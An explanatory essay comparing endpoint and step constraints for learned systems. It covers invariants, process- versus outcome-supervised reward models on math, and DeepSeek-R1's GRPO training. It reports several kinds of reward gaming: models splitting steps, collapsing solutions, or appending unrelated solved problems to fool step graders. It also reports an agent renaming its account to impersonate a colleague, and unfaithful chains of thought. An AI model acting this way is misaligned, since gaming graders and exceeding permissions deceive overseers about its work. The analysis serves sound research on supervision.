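# Constraining what a learned system produces, or constraining the steps it takes

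## The two strategies and what counts as a step

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples or feedback rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most learned systems today are neural networks, including language models, which produce text, and the vision systems in many cars. A neural network is a large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs score well on some measure. These numbers are hard to interpret, so engineers usually place their requirements on something easier to observe. An endpoint constraint is a requirement on the input and the final output that leaves everything between them open. A step constraint is a requirement that every intermediate step must satisfy, whatever the order or number of steps.

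A run has an input x, steps s_1, …, s_T and an output y. The recorded sequence of steps is the trace. An endpoint constraint is a condition E(x, y) on the input and output alone, so two runs with the same input and output either both pass or both fail, whatever steps they took. A step constraint is a condition C on each step s_t, given the input x and the earlier steps s_1, …, s_{t−1}. It must hold for every t from 1 to T, but it does not fix the number of steps T.

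The endpoint strategy, "Limit both ends, release the middle", fixes x and the test that y has to pass, and lets the system find its own way. The step strategy is "Restrict the steps, release the process", where "process" means the choice and order of steps. This term can be confusing because machine-learning researchers use "process" for the steps themselves, and by "process supervision" they mean grading each step.

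Both kinds of constraint can apply to an agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) specify a task partly by a test on the final state and partly by a set of authorised actions. In their running example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent instead renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to another colleague, and waited for 81 turns. It violated the step constraint (no changes to the user directory) as soon as it renamed the account. It also failed the endpoint constraint (repository copied, server running), but this could be established only at the end of the run. If the other colleague had known the location and replied, the run could have passed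 the endpoint test with the account still renamed.

Few real systems rely wholly on one strategy. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research organisation Ought, illustrates this with a search engine. Engineers can tune the whole engine towards results that users rate highly. They can also break the question "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller ones, such as whether the writer is an expert in the field, and build a component for each. Or they can combine the two by building the components and letting user ratings decide how much weight each one gets.

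### A step constraint is not a script

A fixed script also controls the steps, but it determines which one comes next. *State machines* (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a sorting method that has a step constraint but no script. The method repeatedly swaps any two neighbours that are out of order, and stops when there are none. Given the list 4, 1, 3, 2, the first swap can be either the 4 and the 1 or the 3 and the 2. A script would determine which swap comes first, for instance by sweeping from left to right.

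Under the looser rule, every route still ends at 1, 2, 3, 4 and takes exactly four swaps. Abel and colleagues prove this by counting inversions, which are pairs of numbers in the wrong order. The list 4, 1, 3, 2 has four inversions, and each legal swap removes exactly one.

### When valid steps guarantee the result

Sorting by swaps is a case where a condition on the steps secures the result. In general this works when somebody can find a property P of the run so far for which three things are true:

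1. P holds before the first step.
2. If P holds and the next step satisfies C, then P still holds after that step.
3. If the run stops while P holds, then E(x, y) holds.

The proof is by induction. P holds after zero steps by the first fact, and if it holds after t steps, it holds after t + 1 by the second. So P holds after T steps, whatever T is and whichever legal steps the system chose, and E then follows from the third fact. For the sorting method, P is "the list contains the same numbers as the input", which a swap cannot change. The run stops only when no neighbours are out of order, so the final list contains the input's numbers in sorted order.

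MIT's *State Machines* (2015), a textbook chapter, credits this Invariant Principle to the computer scientist Robert Floyd, who formulated it in 1967, and applies it to an algorithm for which P is harder to guess. To compute 3 to the power 5, the algorithm starts with a result r = 1, a base m = 3 and an exponent k = 5. While k is not zero, it multiplies r by m if k is odd, then squares m and halves k, rounding down. The triple (r, m, k) goes from (1, 3, 5) to (3, 9, 2), then (3, 81, 1), then (243, 6561, 0). The numbers change, but r × m^k always equals 243, so r must be 243 when k reaches zero.

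Abel and colleagues call finding such a property "a bit of an art", and this is the main drawback of the step strategy. Checking that each step obeys a rule guarantees little unless somebody has shown that the rule leads to E. There are proofs for sorting and powers, but nobody has one for "write a helpful reply".

### Right answers from wrong steps, and valid steps that lead nowhere

The implication does not run backwards. Suppose Mara buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 6 pens, and the question is how many she has left. A solution reads:

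3 × 12 = 34
34 − 6 = 30

The answer, 30, is correct because two errors cancel. The first line is 2 too low (it should be 36), and the second is 2 too high (34 − 6 is 28). An endpoint constraint that compares the answer with 30 accepts this solution. A step constraint that requires each line to be true arithmetic rejects both lines. The errors don't matter to someone who only needs the number of pens, but a pupil who studies the working learns two false sums.

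Language models can reach correct answers through wrong steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from a model trained on final answers alone. The problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" but gave the correct answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was absurd. How often such solutions occurred depended on how they trained the model.

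The opposite failure is a run in which every step is valid but nothing useful comes out. The MIT chapter uses a puzzle from the film *Die Hard 3*, in which the task is to measure exactly 4 gallons of water with a 3-gallon jug and a 5-gallon jug. The legal moves are to fill a jug to the brim, to empty it, or to pour from one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. This puzzle can be solved, but it becomes impossible if a 9-gallon jug replaces the 5-gallon one. Every legal move then leaves a multiple of 3 gallons in each jug, so a player could make legal moves forever without measuring 4 gallons.

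Even with the original jugs, a player can fill and empty the small one indefinitely without breaking a rule. Floyd therefore separated partial correctness, which means that any result the program gives is right, from termination, which means that it gives a result. The induction above proves only partial correctness. The sorting method terminates because every swap reduces the number of inversions, which cannot fall below zero, but no quantity decreases this way when a player fills and empties a jug. Similarly, a derivation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, can be valid throughout and prove nothing that anyone wanted to know. Something besides the step constraint has to direct the steps toward a goal.

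### How errors accumulate

The induction also requires every step to satisfy C, and learned systems make mistakes. If each step independently satisfies C with probability 0.99, the probability that ten steps all satisfy it is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. For a hundred steps, it is about 0.37.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the length of the task. With reliability p per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to s after roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. That chance reaches 50% after 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and after 693 steps if each is 99.9% reliable. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore multiply the length of task that a system completes.

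All this assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. Measured results can be worse or better than those assumptions predict. In *h1* (2025), a model solved about 83% of single grade-school mathematics problems but 35% of chains of two, compared with a predicted 69%. Sinha and colleagues found one reason long runs do worse than the formula predicts. When they planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers, its later answers became less accurate, though the effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering. In contrast, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of 20 linked software subtasks and found that they passed 33 percentage points more often than the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks. Part of that gap may come from the grading, which covers only the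 last subtask and the earlier results it depends on. The 90% figure is best treated as a baseline for comparison, since a real system may do much better or much worse.

When an error is corrected, a run's chance of success is no longer simply the product of the steps' success rates. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and the typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because all the runs failed, the figures do not show how often agents recover in runs that succeed. But they do suggest that a check on the steps could often have found an error early in the run.

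### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that brought more reward more likely. The reward depends only on the final result under outcome supervision, and on grades for the individual steps under process supervision. The grader can be a person, a program that compares answers, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict the grade.

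Rewards usually stand in for something harder to measure, so a system can score well on the measure without doing what it was meant to capture. This is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable under strong pressure to optimise it. Uesato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction, which might nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates Skalse and colleagues' strict definition of a safe reward, under which a stand-in reward is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward.

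One of Ought's main reasons for supervising steps rather than outcomes was that a system cannot then game the outcome measure. Uesato and colleagues make the argument more precise. If people grade each of the assistant's actions on its merits, a later shift in the users' preferences does not raise the grade of the action that caused it, so training does not favour such actions. The step grades can still be inaccurate, however, and a system can learn to produce steps that merely look good to the grader.

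### Hard and soft constraints, in training and at run time

A constraint is soft if training only encourages it through rewards and penalties, because the system will tend to satisfy it but may still break it on an unfamiliar input. A hard constraint cannot be violated when the system runs. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) surveys methods of both kinds, and one of its examples is the rule that every shark is a fish. Engineers can penalise an image classifier during training whenever it labels a picture "shark" but not "fish". These penalties can reduce the amount of labelled data that training needs, but they don't guarantee that the classifier will follow the rule. Engineers can also add a final layer that switches on "fish" whenever "shark" is on, so that no picture can be labelled "shark" without "fish". This layer guarantees only that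 the labels follow the rule. The classifier may still mistake a dolphin for a shark, and will then label it a fish as well.

When a constraint applies is separate from how strictly it binds. A constraint used in training changes the network's weights and is not used again. A run-time constraint acts on each output or step, which adds some computation to every run. The same tool can be used at both stages. Uesato and colleagues used reward models to provide reward in training and to choose among 96 sampled solutions to each problem at run time. Choosing the best-scored solution did not make the constraint hard, since all 96 may contain a bad step and the reward model may misjudge them. A run-time check is hard only if it is exact and nothing can bypass it.

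### Written steps and hidden computation

Constraining a system's steps requires first deciding what a step is. In the sorting method it is a swap, and for an agent it can be an action such as renaming an account. For a language model answering a question, the usual choice is a line of its chain of thought, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. Writing out intermediate steps improves performance on many reasoning problems and gives people something to read and grade.

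But the network also performs a great deal of arithmetic to produce each word, and the text shows none of it. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) likewise treats the chain of thought as an account that may omit or distort information that influenced the answer. A condition on the written steps therefore constrains the text directly, but it constrains the underlying computation only as far as the text reflects it.

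*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) examines latent reasoning, in which a model carries out its intermediate steps as internal numbers and writes down only the answer, leaving no text of the steps to grade. To find out whether those steps affect the answer, researchers have to alter or erase them and see whether the answer changes.

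## Mathematics problems: grading the answer or grading each line

Outcome supervision and process supervision are fairly easy to compare on mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer and a person who knows the subject can check each line. Researchers can train models on the same problems, vary what they grade, and examine both the answers and the working. Two early comparisons, from 2022 and 2023, seemed to disagree about whether grading each line produces more correct answers. The models they used are now old, but later work still uses the same methods.

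### Building the two kinds of reward model

Both comparisons relied on reward models. To build one, researchers have a language model write many solutions to each training problem, then train a second model to predict a label at each line. In an outcome reward model, the label for every line is whether the solution ended in the right answer, so the prediction after a given line estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. In a process reward model, the label is whether all the lines so far are correct, and people supplied these labels in both early comparisons. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, meaning a line that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Lines before the mistake counted as correct, and that line and all later ones as incorrect.

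Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 15 rolls, sells 38 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 2. The question is how many bags she fills, and the right answer is 11. A model writes three lines and answers 16:

| Line | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 15 = 60 | incorrect | correct |
| 60 − 38 = 32 | incorrect | incorrect |
| 32 ÷ 2 = 16 | incorrect | incorrect |

The mistake is in the second line, since 60 − 38 is 22. The outcome label counts against the first line too, although that line is correct. The arithmetic in the third line is right, but it continues from a wrong number, so the process label is still "incorrect". In the earlier example of Mara's pens, where two errors cancelled, every line would get a "correct" outcome label and an "incorrect" process label.

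A trained reward model can score new solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used the outcome reward model's prediction at the end of a solution as the solution's score. For the process reward model, they multiplied the predicted probabilities that each line is correct. If those were 0.98, 0.05 and 0.10 for the baker's three lines, the solution would score about 0.005. A correct solution with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97 would score 0.92. Multiplying slightly favours short solutions, because ten lines at 0.98 give 0.82 and thirty give 0.55. Using the lowest line score instead made little difference to their results.

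The simplest way to use the scores is "best of N", which samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Uesato and colleagues instead used a weighted vote, adding up the scores of all the samples with the same final answer. Suppose three samples give 16 and score 0.2 each, while two give 11 and score 0.7 and 0.6. A majority vote would choose 16, but the weighted vote chooses 11, by 1.3 to 0.6. The system then presents the highest-scoring solution whose answer is 11.

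### Similar answers, different working

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For outcome supervision, they showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. Some versions added a reward model to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem, and some of these also used it to guide further training. The process reward model learned from 1,560 annotated solutions.

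They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a right answer in which human raters found a wrong step.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
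| Final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human-written solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Outcome reward model supplies the reward | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human-written solutions, then process reward model supplies the reward | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

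The final-answer errors were close, and outcome supervision needed only a few characters of human input per problem, rather than a whole written solution. Errors in the working differed much more. Training directly on final answers, without the human-written solutions, left a trace error of 12.4% at best, while the model with process supervision throughout had 3.8%. But final-answer training did not always lead to more errors in the working. A model that first imitated the human-written solutions, then trained on final answers, and used an outcome reward model to choose among its solutions had a trace error of 3.7%.

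The ranges in the table are wide because the raters often disagreed. The lower figure counts only traces in which both raters found an error, and the upper figure counts those in which either did. The raters gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.34 (1 would be perfect). Because most of these solutions were sound, two raters marking errors at random, at the same rates, would have agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was much better on the training data, which contained many wrong answers, because a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake. The ranges for 12.4% and 3.8% overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is more credible because the model trained on final answers did worse in both matched comparisons in the table.

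Correct working also had a practical benefit. When Uesato and colleagues let the system decline the 30% of problems where its best solution scored lowest, final-answer error on the rest fell about fivefold for models trained on human-written solutions (from 14.1% to 2.7% with the process reward model, for example). It fell about threefold for the model trained on final answers.

### Why an outcome reward model can learn to check steps

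The most surprising result was that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the process labels, which it was not trained on, 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time.

Part of the reason may be that an outcome label depends on lines the model has not yet written. After "4 × 15 = 60", nothing shows that the solution will go wrong later, so a sensible prediction is a high chance of a right answer, which matches the process label. But the pattern also held on the last line, where no later error is possible. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for the network than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. If so, training a network to predict right answers would teach it to check steps.

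This would explain why taking the reward from the outcome reward model cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. Uesato and colleagues warned that it may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

### Harder problems and many more labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison using models built from GPT-4 and MATH, a set of much harder problems. People labelled the lines of each solution positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

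Ending the line-by-line labels at the first error made the comparison fairer. For a correct solution, the outcome label and the process labels both indicate that everything is right. For an incorrect solution, both indicate that there is an error, and the process labels add only its location. Labels on the later lines would have increased process supervision's advantage.

Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used each method to choose one. The process reward model's choice had the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority vote. The gap between the two reward models grew as the number of samples rose. On science and mathematics exams too recent to have been in the models' training data, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

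However, the two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, while the labelled solutions for the process reward model were mostly ones that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model was trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed. They used the large process reward model to supply the labels because human labelling would have cost too much. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. It also did better than a version of outcome supervision in which the labels came from the large model's assessment of the whole solution rather than from a check of the final answer. This rules out the explanation that outcome supervision did worse only because it rewards right answers with wrong working.

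These results are more consistent with the 2022 study than they first seem. When Uesato and colleagues changed only the reward model, final-answer error was 14.8% with the outcome reward model and 14.1% with the process reward model, at most a slight lead for process supervision. They had about 10,000 step labels, roughly an eightieth as many as PRM800K contains. In the later experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and it did better than outcome supervision as the number of step labels grew.

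Difficulty probably matters too. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so learning that another one failed adds little unless we also learn where it failed. But Lightman and colleagues found a gap at every level of difficulty within MATH, which suggests that the number of labels mattered more.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in mathematics. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that process supervision produces a better reward model for evaluating finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test what happens when a model is trained against one.

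The reward model also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each ball a different colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to match again. The reward model accepted a solution that counted five of the thirty possible outcomes as Bob returning the same colour. The correct count is ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of that colour after Alice's move.

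### Two comparisons from 2026

Both early comparisons used learned reward models. Two studies from 2026 instead used programs to grade the steps, which removes the risk that the system being trained will exploit a reward model's errors but limits which steps researchers can grade.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the dataset's own solution, with a penalty if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as that solution. The model solved 63.73% of test problems with the process reward alone and 53.75% with the outcome reward alone. When the two were mixed, it solved 61.10% with nine-tenths of the weight on the process reward,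 57.40% with half and 49.30% with one-tenth.

The ten-point gap is only suggestive, because each figure comes from a single training run. The lowest mixture did worse than the outcome reward alone, perhaps because the two rewards conflict, as Palandye and colleagues propose, or perhaps by chance. The process reward also graded the answer to some extent, since the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer. A valid solution that took another route could earn little credit, which makes this reward closer to a script than to a step constraint.

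Better answers did not come with better working. In a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-only model's traces were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 60% for the mixture that was 90% process. The paper's abstract reports the opposite for process-only training, but its detailed results do not support that. Process-only traces were also the longest and often repeated steps. A model can receive credit for matching calculations even if they don't form a connected argument.

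Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, kept the outcome reward and added a check on individual claims. Their method, verifiable process supervision, first trains a model on artificial examples to write its reasoning in a fixed format. A program can then find each claim and compare it with a known truth. The total reward is

R = R_form + R_acc + λ Σ w_k r_k

where R_form rewards the right format, R_acc rewards an accurate answer, r_k is the score from 0 to 1 for claims of type k, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts. The weights w_k add up to 1 and shift during training towards the types of claim that the model still gets wrong.

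The main test was chess. The model had to find the best move and support it with claims such as "this move captures a pawn" or "Black's chance of winning is 87%", which the program checked against the rules and a chess engine. Claims about whether a move attacks the king soon became easy to get right, so their weight fell from about 0.14 to 0.05. Predictions of the following moves stayed hard, and their weight rose to 0.24.

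With only the outcome reward, two models with 8 billion parameters found the best move in 53.4% and 54.1% of positions. Adding the checks hardly changed these figures (53.6% and 54.5%), but it greatly changed the reasoning. The share of positions in which one of the models chose the move it had itself rated highest rose from 31% to 98.5%.

The same pattern appeared on GSM8K with a smaller model. Accuracy was 76.0% with the outcome reward and 76.3% with the added checks, while the share of correct arithmetic claims rose from 66% to 91%. The final answer agreed with the model's working in 89% of cases, up from 62%. These checks show that a calculation is correct, but not that it is the right calculation for the problem.

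The two studies disagree on accuracy. Kim and colleagues' results match the 2022 pattern, in which grading the steps improved the reasoning much more than the answers. They are also the better evidence, because the pattern held in two subjects and for three models. But their method needs a fixed format and claims already known to be true or false, which few tasks outside games and arithmetic provide.

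### The cost of step labels

PRM800K took a lot of work to label. Labellers first had to pass a screening test of 30 solutions, and Lightman and colleagues kept inserting solutions with known errors to catch careless work. They saved some effort by labelling the most convincing wrong solutions, which they estimated was 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones.

Machines can also supply the labels. Google's *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) produced more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotators. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) also removed the need for known answers. They had a language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every line. On 788 lines that the researchers labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.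 Giving the checking model the right answer made the training data slightly worse, because the model then tended to approve flawed lines in solutions that ended correctly.

An even cheaper method draws on the effect that Uesato and colleagues noticed. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judges each line of a solution and then predicts whether the answer is right, but is rewarded only for that prediction. Checking the lines helps with the prediction, so training improves the checks too. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome, scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong line. The best reward model of Rahman and colleagues, more than three times as large, scored 67.5. Label cost is therefore a much weaker objection to process supervision in mathematics than it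 was in 2023. Accuracy is still a concern, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes finding the first error as difficult even for strong process reward models.

### Gaming the step grades

A model trained to grade steps can be good enough to choose among finished solutions and still fail as a source of reward, because training reinforces the steps it grades too highly. According to *VeriGate* (2026), an answer check is reliable but gives one grade per solution, while a process reward model grades every step but may be biased and open to reward hacking.

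Rahman and colleagues saw models exploit the reward in several ways. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, models split easy operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 3/4, but splitting the three correct steps into twelve raises the score to 12/13 with the same error. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step. Without strict format rules, some models added an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the reward model graded that one instead.

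Their best-known result avoided these problems by using the step checks indirectly. The reward model wrote out a check of every line, then gave one verdict on the whole solution, which was the only reward. A model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.9% for a model trained on known answers. Penalties for too many or too few steps can make direct step rewards workable, but each formula needed its own fix. DeepSeek had earlier abandoned step rewards for its R1 model, partly because of reward hacking.

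### Judging steps outside mathematics

Even in mathematics, a correct step is not always a good one. Lightman and colleagues needed the neutral label for lines that were valid but did not advance the solution. Early in the project, labellers rated several candidate lines at each point, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive line, or a neutral one if none was positive. Some solutions then went on indefinitely, with reasonable lines but hardly any progress.

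The judgement is looser still when a model uses tools. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,731 step labels on 485 tasks that required tools such as a search engine and a calculator. Annotators marked a step correct if it was "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer", which depends on what the annotator thinks will work, unlike checking that 60 − 38 = 22. Each step contained a thought, a choice of tool and an input for the tool, any of which could be wrong separately, so the researchers also had to decide how much to count as one step. Process reward models were still 19% more accurate than outcome reward models at picking a successful run by a base model, and 11% more accurate for a fine-tuned one. A language model supplied the training labels, so the result does not show that people can label such steps cheaply or consistently.

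In some tasks, grading the steps demands more knowledge than the graders have. Uesato and colleagues point out that a program can measure a computer chip's power consumption and area, but grading each decision in its layout requires an expert in chip design. In other tasks, the steps are easier to grade than the result. A person has to read a whole book to judge a summary of it, but can check a summary of one passage in minutes. Researchers have trained models to summarise books by grading these short summaries and combining them.

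Uesato and colleagues expected a larger difference between outcome and process supervision outside mathematics. A false line in the solution to a word problem usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers also discourages false lines. But with the assistant trained on user satisfaction, the bad steps can raise the ratings, and a reward model trained to predict the ratings could learn to score those steps highly.

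## DeepSeek-R1: rewarding only the final answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model R1 in January 2025. R1 and an earlier version, R1-Zero, are the best-documented models trained mainly by rewarding final results, because DeepSeek published its methods, data and failed attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 influenced many other AI researchers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Newer models have far surpassed R1's scores.

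R1-Zero is a purer test of outcome supervision than R1. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. The team skipped the usual stage of imitating example solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

### A reward that a program can calculate

DeepSeek told R1-Zero to write its reasoning first and its answer second, with markers around each. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. For a mathematics problem, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For a programming problem, it depended on whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward went to outputs with the markers in the right places.

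Neither part of the reward depended on what the model wrote between the markers, so the solution about Mara's pens, in which two false sums led to the right number, would have earned the full reward. The reward is an endpoint constraint plus one rule about layout.

Rewarding only the final answer also limits the choice of training problems. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics problems went up to international olympiad level, but every answer was a number, an expression or an equation. The team left out proofs because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct.

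### Group relative policy optimisation

The algorithm that turned these rewards into changes to the network is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each solution with other solutions to the same problem. The model writes 16 solutions to a question, and a solution with reward r_i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

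Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If all 16 follow the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each total reward, so the advantages don't change.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
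|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

A right answer therefore counts for more when it is rare. If all 16 answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that group. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Training then makes solutions with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. Let u_i be the probability of solution i under the adjusted network, divided by its probability under the network that wrote it. The algorithm maximises

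(1/16) Σ min(u_i A_i, clip(u_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

where "clip" moves u_i to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, there is no further gain from making a right solution more than 1.2 times as probable, or a wrong one less than 0.8 times as probable, so a single group cannot change the network too much. D measures how far the network has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek made this penalty small (β = 0.001) and updated the reference copy regularly, so the model could still change a great deal over the whole of training.

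Every line of a solution gets the same advantage, so training reinforces false lines in solutions that reach the right answer and discourages good lines in solutions that don't. Over many groups, this tends to average out for lines that affect the answer, since helpful lines appear more often in solutions that get it right. But the reward does not steer the model away from false lines that leave the answer unchanged.

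PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, is designed to be more precise. It adds a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial solution. DeepSeek decided against this because the value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, and because the final reward is hard to predict when a model reasons at length and may later revise or contradict what it has written.

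### What changed during training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions, and the model generated more than 5 million solutions in total. Before training, it solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote among several solutions. The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, a benchmark with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

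The traces also grew longer throughout training, eventually reaching thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek did not reward length or show the model any long examples. But it initially limited each output to 32,768 tokens, and when it doubled this limit after 8,200 updates, both the length and the scores jumped. The late gains therefore came partly from DeepSeek's decision to raise the limit.

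R1-Zero began to check its work, go back and try other approaches, although its reinforcement learning included no examples of this. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after about 8,000 updates, around when DeepSeek raised the limit on response length. In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, reaches an awkward fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original. These word counts don't measure how often rechecking found a real error.

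It is also unclear how much of this was new to the model. The base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether this mattered, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version, so a model can improve without copied reasoning traces.

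But in DeepSeek's early experiments, two other small models did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their outputs became longer and more repetitive. This fits how GRPO works, since a model that never solves a problem gets no accuracy signal from that problem.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step-level reward models

DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, in general reasoning, unlike arithmetic, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be unreliable and people cannot label enough steps. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates training.

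The last reason applies equally to learned graders of final answers, and DeepSeek used learned graders for neither answers nor steps in reasoning tasks. It saw the problem with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the performance of the model being trained fell on programming contests. When training R1, it therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. DeepSeek wanted exact checks, which are easier to find for answers than for steps.

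The evidence against step rewards is weaker than the evidence for outcome rewards. DeepSeek judged that the benefits of step rewards were small compared with the extra computation, but it published no scores to show this. It agreed that process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested. It also cautioned that its failure does not prove the approach cannot work. The labelling objection has weakened since then, as automatic labels have become cheaper and more accurate.

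DeepSeek had no more success with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in the Go program AlphaGo. The method splits a solution into parts, explores several continuations of each, and uses a value model to decide which to pursue. Text allows far more continuations than a board game does, and the team could not train a value model accurate enough to keep improving the system.

### Mixed languages and the cost of correcting them

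R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese. The base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages, and the reward didn't depend on which language the model reasoned in.

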